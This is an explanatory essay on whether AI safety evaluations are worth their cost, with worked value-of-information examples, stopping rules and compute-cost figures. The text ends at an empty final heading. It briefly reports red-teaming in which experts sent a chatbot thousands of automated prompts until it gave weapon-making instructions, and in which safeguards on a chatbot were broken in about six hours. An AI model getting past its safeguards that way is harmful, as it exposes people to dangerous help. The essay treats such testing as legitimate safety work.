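# The cost-effectiveness of AI safety evaluations

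## What a safety evaluation costs and what it can change

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. AI developers test their own models before release, and outside evaluators (government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms) test some of them again. Evaluations take money, computing power, experts' hours and calendar time. They are worth these resources only if the results lead someone to make a better decision about the system than they would have made otherwise.

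*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts the design of an evaluation from the decision it should inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows the worry to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the targeted power stations or waterworks. The designers then ask which ability these insiders lack, and settle on moving between machines inside a network while running malicious code. The final step is to set a threshold, and here the system counts as dangerous if its code manages this and does damage in 10% of attempts. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute about what counts as dangerous does far more harm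 once the results are in. The procedure also saves money. Insiders already know the target, so the designers don't need to test the system's skill at scouting a network from outside.

### The main kinds of evaluation

Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body that took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025, sorts its methods into four kinds, which cover most of current practice:

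- A question set puts a list of questions to a model and scores the answers, usually by software.
- An agent task places the model in a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act) and checks whether it can finish a job of many steps.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model and try to provoke harmful behaviour or break its safeguards.
- An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who do not, the latter typically working with ordinary tools such as internet search.

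Agent tasks can be long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test called The Last Ones, in which the model has to steal data from a simulated company network through 32 linked steps. Red-teaming often combines human skill with brute force. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four experts at the institute used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced weapon-making instructions it had at first refused to give.

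Kinds of safety evaluation differ considerably in cost and coverage. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests are cheap enough to run across many areas of concern, whereas red-teaming covers fewer areas and usually tries each scenario only once. Uplift trials take so much time and care that no evaluator can run one for every danger. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency NIST likewise recommends automated question sets and tasks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

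The four kinds of evaluation differ in what they measure as well as in what they cost. A red-team exercise typically ends once the model produces harmful text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the text, and that red-team reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve by web search alone. Only an uplift trial makes that comparison directly. If a decision depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do, a question set may be poor value even if it is cheap.

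### The costs from design to decision

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the British institute builds and runs a question set, in enough detail to show where the costs arise.

The first step is building the test, which is mostly skilled labour. Writers draft open-ended questions that are relevant to a particular route to harm and can't be answered with a simple internet search. They also write grading guidance for each question, defining correct, partly correct and wrong answers. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the writers revise. This cycle typically runs two or three times before the set is final.

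Elicitation comes next. This is the effort evaluators spend on prompts, tools and compute to bring out the most a model can do. Different models respond to different techniques, so the institute tunes its approach for each one. Ideally it would repeat this work for each type of user, with only the tools that user could get. In practice it does this work once per model, with as wide a range of tools as possible, and settles for an estimate of the upper limit of what the model can do.

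To run a model, evaluators must supply the compute or pay the company that hosts it. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the institute usually collects five answers to every question and averages the grades. A set of 300 questions would need 1,500 answers in the final run, in addition to those used for tuning. For agents, the unit is the rollout, one complete attempt at one task, which can be very long. Evaluators ran The Last Ones five times per model, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

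Grading also requires experts. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it too slow and expensive to have specialists mark every answer, so a second AI model does most of the marking, and people with doctorates in the relevant field mark a sample to check it. Human labour can be the largest cost at this stage. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which evaluates mental-health conversations, reports about 125,000 calls to models but identifies the 218 hours of human evaluation as the dominant cost.

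A model's score means little without a comparison, so evaluators measure how well people perform the same tasks, which is called a human baseline. They must recruit participants, decide whether to compare the model with experts or novices, and pay participants in a way that keeps them trying. The institute learned that a bonus for each correct answer can backfire, because some participants typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on.

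After the model has been tested, someone has to read the transcripts of its wrong and partial answers to find out why it fell short. A model that failed because it lacked a tool, or because it was trained to refuse, should be judged differently from one that lacked the knowledge.

All of this takes time, and delay causes losses of its own. In its pilot scheme, the AI Security Institute estimated that a light automated test would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard test with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most intensive kind several weeks. If a release waits for the result, customers go without the product and the developer earns nothing from it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that a developer who delays a release to test further risks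 losing market share to less cautious rivals. The evaluator's accounts include none of these losses. They also omit opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, compute or people. For example, a biologist who spends a week marking answers cannot spend that week designing a better test.

The fixed cost of an evaluation is what it takes to build it, and the marginal cost is what it takes to run it on one more model. Questions, guidance and human baselines are mostly fixed costs, while elicitation, running, analysis and delay are mostly marginal. Marginal cost can differ enormously between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) puts the cost of one run of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test at $197 on GPT-4.5 and under $2 on DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices. Marginal cost also includes expert time as well as compute.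 For each question set, the British institute typically has experts mark 50 answers from each new system to check that the automatic grader still works.

The longer a test stays useful, the less its fixed cost adds to each evaluation. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate a test's shelf life in advance, because models improve quickly and many tests soon become too easy. The cost per model is upkeep plus a share of the building cost, which is a tenth if the suite is used on ten models before it becomes too easy and half if it is used on only two.

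### The decisions a result can inform

After seeing an evaluation's result, a developer can release the model as planned, delay the release, add safeguards, restrict access, or arrange further tests. A government can tighten its own rules on access or prepare defences.

Safeguards are the best-documented response. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional protections because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A prominent example of restricted access is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute also tested Mythos and published its findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times reports that security experts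 cited the findings widely, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model, so any value the publication had was in informing later decisions by defenders and governments.

Developers often use evaluation results to fix a model before deciding whether to release it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before that decision. The British institute's red team, which broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the flaws and report back. Under the British institute's pilot scheme, a worrying or surprising result in a light, cheap test triggers a more intensive and expensive one.

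Evaluators seldom decide whether a system is released. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. An outside evaluation can therefore be accurate and expensive without changing the developer's decision.

### The four outcomes of a test

Given a threshold, a test either flags a system as dangerous or clears it. The system may or may not be dangerous, so there are four possible outcomes.

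| | System is in fact dangerous | System is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | Danger found | False alarm |
| **Test clears it** | Missed danger | Correct clearance |

Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a dangerous system (the left-hand column), and specificity is the probability that it clears a safe one (the right-hand column). A false alarm is a test result that flags a safe system as dangerous. False reassurance is more confidence in a system's safety than a clean test result justifies. It has no cell in the table because it is an error in how people interpret the bottom row. People can trust a clean result too much even when the system is safe, but the error does harm only when the system is dangerous.

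Suppose evaluators test 100 systems, 10 of them dangerous, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The test flags 8 of the dangerous systems and misses 2. It passes 81 of the 90 safe systems and wrongly flags the other 9. Of the 83 systems that pass, 2 are dangerous, so anyone who treats a pass as proof of safety is overconfident about all 83.

Nobody has a tally like this for advanced AI models. An evaluator sees which row a system falls in and has to infer the column, and Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. "Safe" and "dangerous" are also simplifications, since the risk depends on who gets access and which safeguards are in place. The table still helps distinguish the two errors. A stricter test generally catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms.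 Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test can hold back a useful model for no good reason and, in time, erode the trust evaluators will need when they find a real danger.

Analysts can weigh these errors against the cost of testing in several ways. Cost-benefit analysis expresses both costs and benefits in money. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares options by their cost per unit of a result that has no price, such as dollars per dangerous failure found. The value of information is how much seeing a test result before making a decision improves the decision's expected outcome. By this last measure, a test has no value for a decision that no result would change, however accurate the test is.

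### Who pays and who bears the loss

Developers pay for the tests they run themselves. For outside tests the money comes from taxes, donations or the developers again.

The New York Times puts the British government's backing for its institute at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million, compared with about $10 million for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also does research and advises government, so dividing its budget by the number of models tested would not give the cost of an evaluation.

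METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models, so the companies under test bear part of the cost of its evaluations. OpenAI took on more of this cost in its November 2026 arrangement with four outside assessors, including METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that another of the four, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months, with models, training data, tools and compute from OpenAI. He welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

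A more serious problem is that direct payment can bias the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that many assessors are small enough to depend on the companies they assess, and cite research that found such dependence biased financial audits in management's favour. They are arguing by analogy and advocating a different funding scheme, but an assessor who hopes for another contract does have a reason to prefer the bottom row of the table.

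When a false alarm delays a safe model, the developer loses revenue and its customers go without the product. When a test misses a danger, much of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker has disabled. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure because companies have too little incentive to reduce harms that others suffer. The law could shift some of the loss back to the developer, but Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability rules can do so, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because model developers, application builders and users share responsibility. A test can therefore be worth running for society even if it costs the company more than it saves the company.

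## How to calculate whether an evaluation is worth its cost

The value of information is the loss a decision-maker expects to avoid by seeing an evaluation's result before choosing, and it is the most anyone should pay for the evaluation. Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied one company's testing of an AI job interviewer. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, they trace this definition to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments (1953) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard published his information value theory in 1966.

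*The Value of Information in War* illustrates Howard's theory with a person deciding whether to buy an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50. If the umbrella costs $20, the person should buy it when there is no forecast. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy it only if heavy rain was coming, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18.

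### A release decision worked through

Unlike the perfect forecast, evaluations make mistakes, so a decision-maker also has to work out how much to trust each result. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A developer has a new model ready to release. If the model is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss of $2 billion, including harm to outsiders as well as to the company. Holding the model back prevents this loss but costs $50 million whether or not the model is dangerous. Before any test, the decision-maker estimates a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. The available test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

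The decision-maker first chooses the best action based on prior beliefs, without a test. Releasing has an expected cost of $40 million (2% of $2 billion), compared with $50 million for holding back, so releasing is the better choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe, likewise holds that executives making a go/no-go decision need the probability of each consequence under each action.

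The next step is to use Bayes' rule to revise the probability that the model is dangerous in light of the test result. The test flags a dangerous model in 1.6% of cases (80% of 2%) and a safe one in 4.9% (5% of 98%), so it raises a flag in 6.5% of cases. After a flag, the probability of danger is 1.6 divided by 6.5, or about 25%. The other 93.5% of cases end in a clean result, including the 0.4% in which the test misses a dangerous model, so the probability of danger after a clean result is 0.4 divided by 93.5, or about 0.43%.

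The decision-maker now chooses again for each result. If the evaluation flags the model, releasing it would cost about $492 million on average, so holding it back, which costs $50 million, is better. If the result is clean, releasing the model costs about $8.6 million on average, so releasing it is better.

The last step is to calculate the expected cost with the test and subtract it from the expected cost without it. Holding back after a flag contributes $3.25 million (6.5% of $50 million) and releasing after a clean result contributes $8 million, so the expected cost with the test is $11.25 million. Without the test, it is $40 million. The test is therefore worth up to $28.75 million, which has to cover its full cost, including the cost of any delay to the release.

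A perfect test would lead the developer to hold back only the 2% of models that are dangerous, at an average cost of $1 million, so it would be worth $39 million. Analysts can calculate this upper limit without knowing a test's accuracy, and can reject any proposed evaluation that costs more.

The same answer comes from setting catches against false alarms. With p for the prior probability of danger, L for the loss from releasing a dangerous model and H for the cost of holding back:

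value = p × sensitivity × (L − H) − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H

A catch saves $1.95 billion and happens 1.6% of the time, so catches are worth $31.2 million on average. A false alarm wastes $50 million and happens 4.9% of the time, so false alarms cost $2.45 million on average. The difference is again $28.75 million. This shorter calculation works when the decision-maker would release the model if it weren't tested and hold it back if the test flagged it. If the evaluators overestimate the test's sensitivity, they also overestimate its value.

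### Results that cannot change the decision

If the prior probability of danger is 0.2% instead of 2%, the same test is worth only about $0.6 million, because catching dangerous models saves $3.1 million on average and false alarms cost $2.5 million. At 0.1%, the test is worth nothing because a flag would not change the decision to release. The probability of danger after a flag would be only about 1.6%, and releasing at that probability costs about $32 million on average, which is still less than the cost of holding back.

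| Prior probability of danger | Choice without the test | Choice after a flag | Choice after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | Release | Release | Nothing |
| 0.2% | Release | Hold back | Release | $0.6 million |
| 2% | Release | Hold back | Release | $28.75 million |
| 5% | Hold back | Hold back | Release | $25.6 million |
| 15% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Nothing |

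Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease between which a test is worthwhile. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In the release example, where holding the model back corresponds to treatment, the thresholds are about 0.16% and 10.9% if the test is free, and about 0.5% and 9.7% if it costs $5 million.

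Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that these thresholds lead to too little testing because they are derived as if sensitivity and specificity were fixed. Many medical tests return a score, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The same is true of AI evaluations that return a success rate. Suppose that requiring stronger evidence before flagging a model lowered the sensitivity in the example to 50% but raised the specificity to 99.5%. At a prior of 0.1%, where the original test was worthless, the adjusted test would be worth about $0.7 million.

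A test is also worthless if nobody can act on its result. Zhang and Esposito prove this for a company that monitors a deployed AI system. If the schedule of repairs is fixed in advance, evaluation doesn't change the expected loss, and the company loses the money it spent on testing. In their example, exactly one of two possible faults is real and will cost the company 10 units, while each repair costs 1.

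- A company that can make two repairs will fix both without a test and expect to gain 8. With a test it makes only the useful repair and gains 9, so the test is worth 1.
- A company that can make only one repair has to guess, and expects to gain 4. With a test it gains 9, so the test is worth 5.
- A company that can make no repairs gains nothing from the test.

A company therefore can't sensibly set its testing budget without considering its capacity for repairs. At the company Zhang and Esposito studied, reviewers scored a new batch of interviews roughly every two weeks, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company was limited more by its capacity for repairs than by a lack of information, though Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

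*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting standard in which evaluators state which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. Gekker and colleagues would also ask whether experts will weigh the result alongside other evidence or it will automatically produce a verdict. An analyst needs these answers before estimating any losses.

### Choosing between evaluations

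Putting a price on a missed danger is difficult, and an organisation with a fixed budget may not need to. It can turn to cost-effectiveness analysis, where the figure to look at is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the more expensive option divided by the extra results it brings:

(cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (results of B − results of A)

Suppose evaluation A costs $100,000 and finds 10 dangerous failures, while evaluation B costs $400,000 and finds 16. The average cost is $10,000 per failure for A and $25,000 for B. But a buyer who chooses B over A pays an extra $300,000 to find six more failures, or $50,000 each. If finding a failure is worth $40,000, A is the better choice even though B's average is below $40,000, because the six additional failures cost more to find than finding them is worth. If finding a failure is worth $80,000, B is the better choice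 despite its higher average.

The average cost per finding is especially misleading when tests overlap, because repeated findings add nothing. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) gives an example from software security, in which AI agents searched code libraries for flaws not yet publicly known. With full guidance, an openly available model found such flaws at $0.17 each, compared with $0.67 for a proprietary model. Three audits by the open model found 25 distinct flaws, 10 of which appeared in all three. A single audit therefore found 15 to 20 flaws on average, and two further audits added only 5 to 10 new ones. If the audits cost the same, each new flaw from the later two cost roughly three to eight times as much as a flaw from the first.

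The same reasoning applies to how deep an evaluation should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and estimates their cost, with very high uncertainty. An audit at the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Moving up from the lowest level therefore adds at least $400,000 to $700,000. In the release example, each additional percentage point of sensitivity is worth $390,000. If a deeper audit worked like a more sensitive test, it would have to add one or two points to cover the extra cost, or 10 to 18 points with a prior of 0.2%.

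In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, did this kind of accounting for programmes that train and recruit safety researchers, rather than for evaluations. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which weight a year of work by the researcher's role and ability and by the topic's relevance to safety. It counted only benefits beyond what participants would have produced anyway. A workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 research years, at about $306 each. With $75,000 less in prize money, it would still have produced 250. The last $75,000 therefore added an estimated 110 research years at about $680 each, more than twice the average.

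A social event at the same conference had a far better average, about $35 per research year, but the modellers thought it would scale much less well than the workshop. They also warned that a programme with a low score could still have value as part of a portfolio. The model did not assess evaluations, and research years would be a poor measure of their value, since an evaluation can prevent a disaster without producing any research.

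### When to stop testing

Evaluators can nearly always run another batch of questions or another week of red-teaming, so they have to decide when to stop. Dalal and Mallows proposed a stopping rule for software companies in 1988. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a statistical note with the same title as their paper, explains the rule with a worked example.

In the simplest version, every undiscovered bug turns up at the same rate μ per day of testing. A day of testing costs f, which includes the loss from delaying release. Fixing a bug after release costs c more than fixing it before. If R bugs remain, another day of testing finds about μR of them and saves c × μR. Testing should stop when this saving no longer exceeds f, which is when about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

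Nobody knows how many bugs remain, but the number found so far gives an estimate. If testers have found k bugs by day t, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) should be left. Putting the two together gives the rule, which is to stop as soon as

(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k

The note applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, in which a day of testing costs as much as fixing five bugs after release. The cheapest policy is to stop testing after 82 days, when testers have found 989 bugs and can expect about 261 to remain. If a day of testing cost only as much as fixing one bug after release, the cheapest policy would be to test until about day 166, which would still leave about 52 bugs.

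Dalal and Mallows assumed that testers know how quickly they will find faults. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), they call this assumption crucial and say it holds when the same teams build and test modules of similar design. They then adapt the method to cases where testers must estimate the rate as they go. A new AI model with unfamiliar abilities fits the original assumption even less well. The number of faults is also a poor guide to harm when a single fault can affect many users. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* therefore uses the system's expected reliability, the number of units deployed and their expected use to predict failures in the field and their cost.

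Recent work on AI systems concentrates on failures that nobody has seen yet, since developers can often fix or plan for known ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. It starts from the problem of estimating, from the animals recorded so far, how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The classic answer, the Good-Turing estimator of 1953, is the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. Similarly, in the security audits, 15 of 51 distinct flaws each turned up in only one of 24 audits.

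A developer who recalculates this estimate after every session and stops at the first reassuring value may have stopped when, by chance, few new failures had appeared. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. For each candidate probability, their procedure places imaginary bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least that high. The bets gain a little in every session without a new failure and lose when one appears. If the claim were true, the bets would not be expected to make money, so large winnings are evidence against it. The developer sets a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops once the bound falls below ε. With probability at least 1 − α, the true chance of a new kind of failure is then below ε. On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing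 estimate corrected for repeated checking.

Li and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to the developer, who could base it on a cost calculation. Further testing is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of the extra tests. The expected saving is the reduction in the chance of an unseen failure, multiplied by the number of sessions after release and the loss per failure. The developer would have to count only failures of similar severity, because the bound does not distinguish between a lost file and a successful attack on a power station.

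After release, the question becomes how often to test again. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a result loses value as the system, its users and its suppliers change. If sampling error is small, the best interval between tests is

√(2c/(κq))

Here c is the cost of a round of testing, q measures how fast the system's reliability drifts, and κ measures how expensive it is to act on an outdated estimate. A test that costs four times as much should therefore run half as often. The company's records lacked some of these inputs, so Zhang and Esposito could not calculate the company's best testing interval. But they estimated that after about five weeks without testing, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest recorded update had occurred. The data were consistent with anything from 1 to 21 weeks.

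### When the inputs are guesses

Analysts lack a long record of past releases from which to estimate the probability that a new model is dangerous, and the cost of a disaster that has never happened is also uncertain. An analyst can make the same test look like a bargain or a waste of money by choosing these two numbers. The table gives the value of the test from the release example, with the cost of holding back still at $50 million.

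| Prior probability of danger | Loss of $0.5 billion | Loss of $2 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nothing | $0.6 million | $13.4 million |
| 2% | $4.75 million | $28.75 million | $6.75 million |
| 10% | $33.75 million | $3.75 million | Nothing |

A larger potential loss does not always make a test more valuable. A test is most valuable when the expected loss from releasing the model is close to the cost of holding it back, because the decision is hardest then. At a prior of 10% and a loss of $10 billion, a clean result from this test would not justify release, so the developer should hold the model back without testing. Very large losses also require much better tests. With a prior of 2% and a loss of $100 billion, a test with 95% specificity could change the decision only if its sensitivity were above about 97.7%.

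Break-even analysis, one of several ways to handle uncertain inputs, calculates what an input would have to be for the test to cover its cost. In the release example with a prior of 2%, a $5 million test pays for itself if the loss is between about $0.5 billion and $10.4 billion. People who disagree about the exact loss may still agree that it falls within this range.

Zhang and Esposito apply break-even analysis to a real evaluation programme at a company that paid its reviewers $7,806 a month. By September 2026, the company was receiving about 428 fewer support tickets about interviews each month than if those tickets had kept pace with tickets about technical problems. If the programme caused the whole reduction, each avoided ticket cost about $18. But every part of the system went through evaluation, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the reduction the programme caused.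 Zhang and Esposito instead calculate the share it would have to cause to cover its cost. That share is 18% if a ticket costs the company $100 to handle, and 73% if it costs $25. Engineers can at least form an opinion about whether the programme achieved that much. The figures leave out the time engineers spent on repairs, and the reduction is much smaller if averaged over June to September.

Break-even figures can also depend heavily on how often an organisation uses what it has built. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) calculates how many staff hours an AI tool must save on each job to justify its cost. The required saving is

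(C/N + c)/r

where C is the fixed cost, N the number of jobs, c the running cost per job and r the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 and staff at $150 an hour, the tool must save about 67 hours per job over 10 jobs but only 14 hours over 50. The paper sets a strict standard for success: the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the hours saved must exceed the break-even figure. An evaluator could use the same formula to decide whether to build a new test suite, with models tested in place of jobs.

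Sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a test's sensitivity) varies the inputs to see which ones most affect the result. For example, the default in the field-building model was that research lost 20% of its value for each year of delay, so one research year now was worth as much as six done eight years later. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one research year now would be worth only 0.23 of a year done then. This assumption alone could determine whether programmes for students looked better than programmes for professionals.

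The assumed failure rate can affect the cost of a test just as much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many prompts a model must answer without a harmful response to halve the odds that it is the riskier of two candidates. If the riskier model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and the safer one to 0.5%, the answer is 138 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur's formula gives about 1,400. The number of prompts is inversely proportional to the assumed rate, so evaluators who are unsure of the rate by a factor of ten are unsure of the cost of running and grading the test by about the same factor.

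Analysts can also use a range of priors instead of a single guess. For a one-off decision, a range has the same effect as its average. Someone who thinks 0.2% and 3.8% equally likely should act as if the probability were 2%. The range becomes informative when the test is worth buying at one end but not at the other. The decision-maker can then estimate the value of narrowing the range before commissioning the test, using the same steps used to value the test itself. A few days of expert interviews or a cheap preliminary test might be enough to narrow it.

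These methods show when the missing numbers matter, although they do not supply them. In the release example, a $100,000 question set is easy to justify because it pays for itself at any prior between about 0.17% and 10.8%. The case for a $20 million programme depends much more on the prior, which has to lie between about 1.4% and 6.3%, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

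## How to count compute

Evaluators can estimate the compute bill for an evaluation before they start, using this formula:

compute cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per rollout × price per token + grading + hardware

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and the evaluators run each task five times in each of two configurations. If each run uses a million tokens at $3 per million, the 1,000 runs cost $3,000. The factors multiply, so doubling both the repeats and the tokens per run raises the cost to $12,000.

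In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models on 398 tasks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for a total of 23,880 attempts, or rollouts. AISI capped each rollout at between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark (a standard set of tasks). If every rollout had reached its cap, the models would have used about 329 billion tokens, but most rollouts ended sooner because the model had solved the task or started repeating itself. A cost estimate should therefore use the number of tokens evaluators expect each rollout to use, which can be far below the cap.

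The price per token is an average of several prices. Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and usually discount text the model has recently read. Prices also differ widely between models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

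Grading covers the compute for AI models that mark the answers. Hardware covers the machines on which agents run programs or train their own models.

The formula gives the cost of the final runs, but evaluators usually pay for other runs too. They need pilot runs to tune prompts and check the software. Some runs also fail for technical reasons. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent which exceeds a company's limit on requests can stop without reporting an error, so the software records a wrong answer. Unless evaluators notice and pay to repeat the run, they will underestimate the model. They may also have to discard results that looked good. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one scaffold's runs when they discovered that it contained examples from the test and dropped it.

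A rough way to account for failed runs and pilots is to divide the cost of the final runs by the share of runs that work, then add the cost of the pilots. If a fifth of runs fail for technical reasons and pilots cost 30% as much as the final runs, the total is 1.55 times the cost of the final runs alone.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Evaluators rarely publish what agent tests cost, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is an exception. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. These benchmarks do not test for dangerous capabilities, but a test of whether an agent can break into a network has the same kinds of cost.

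One pass cost $13 on average for the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 for the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which gives agents tasks to do on websites. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on it because that would have cost an estimated $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

They also relied mostly on single runs, because repeats were too expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000. It cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed in all eight runs. A company that wants to rely on an agent needs to know how consistently it succeeds. An evaluator worried about a cyberattack may care more about whether the agent ever succeeds, which also requires repeated runs.

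*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 rollouts and 54 models by October 2026. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because of the expense.

Spending more did not reliably raise accuracy. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. Hugging Face reports that on Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored 42%. On GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models with more and less reasoning, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the extra reasoning did not raise accuracy.

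Extra compute may still help. A run can be expensive because its price per token is high, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens on six of the nine benchmarks. The increases in reasoning were also small. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, in tests where a rollout often used hundreds of thousands of tokens in total. Because most runs weren't repeated, chance probably explains some of the 21 disappointing comparisons. But the results do show that evaluators have to try several setups to find the upper limit of what a model can do, rather than paying only for the most expensive one.

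### When hardware and grading dominate

OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench test agents on machine-learning research, and the agents need their own computers to do it. Hugging Face breaks down the cost of each benchmark.

MLE-bench enters an agent in 75 machine-learning competitions and gives it a graphics processor for 24 hours in each. That is 1,800 hours of processor time, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. The tokens used by o1-preview, a model from 2024, bring the cost of one pass to about $5,500 before grading and retries, so hardware is about half of the total.

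PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 model, the rollouts cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading covers 8,316 separate criteria and costs $66 per paper with a small model, o3-mini. That brings the total for one run to about $9,500, including hardware. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, twice as much as the rollouts. OpenAI also made a cheaper version that grades the code without running it and costs about $4,200 per run.

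Both sets of figures describe models that are now old. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives more recent costs, for hacking exercises with models released up to November 2025. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI, paid under $1 a run for easier exercises and close to $100 for some of the hardest.

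AISI's published token budgets allow a rough estimate of compute costs for models released in 2026, such as Mythos Preview. An attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, can use up to 100 million tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a full-length attempt would cost $120, and five would cost $600. The newest models could cost several times as much per token, but the test's compute would still cost thousands of dollars rather than millions.

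### Why a score needs a budget

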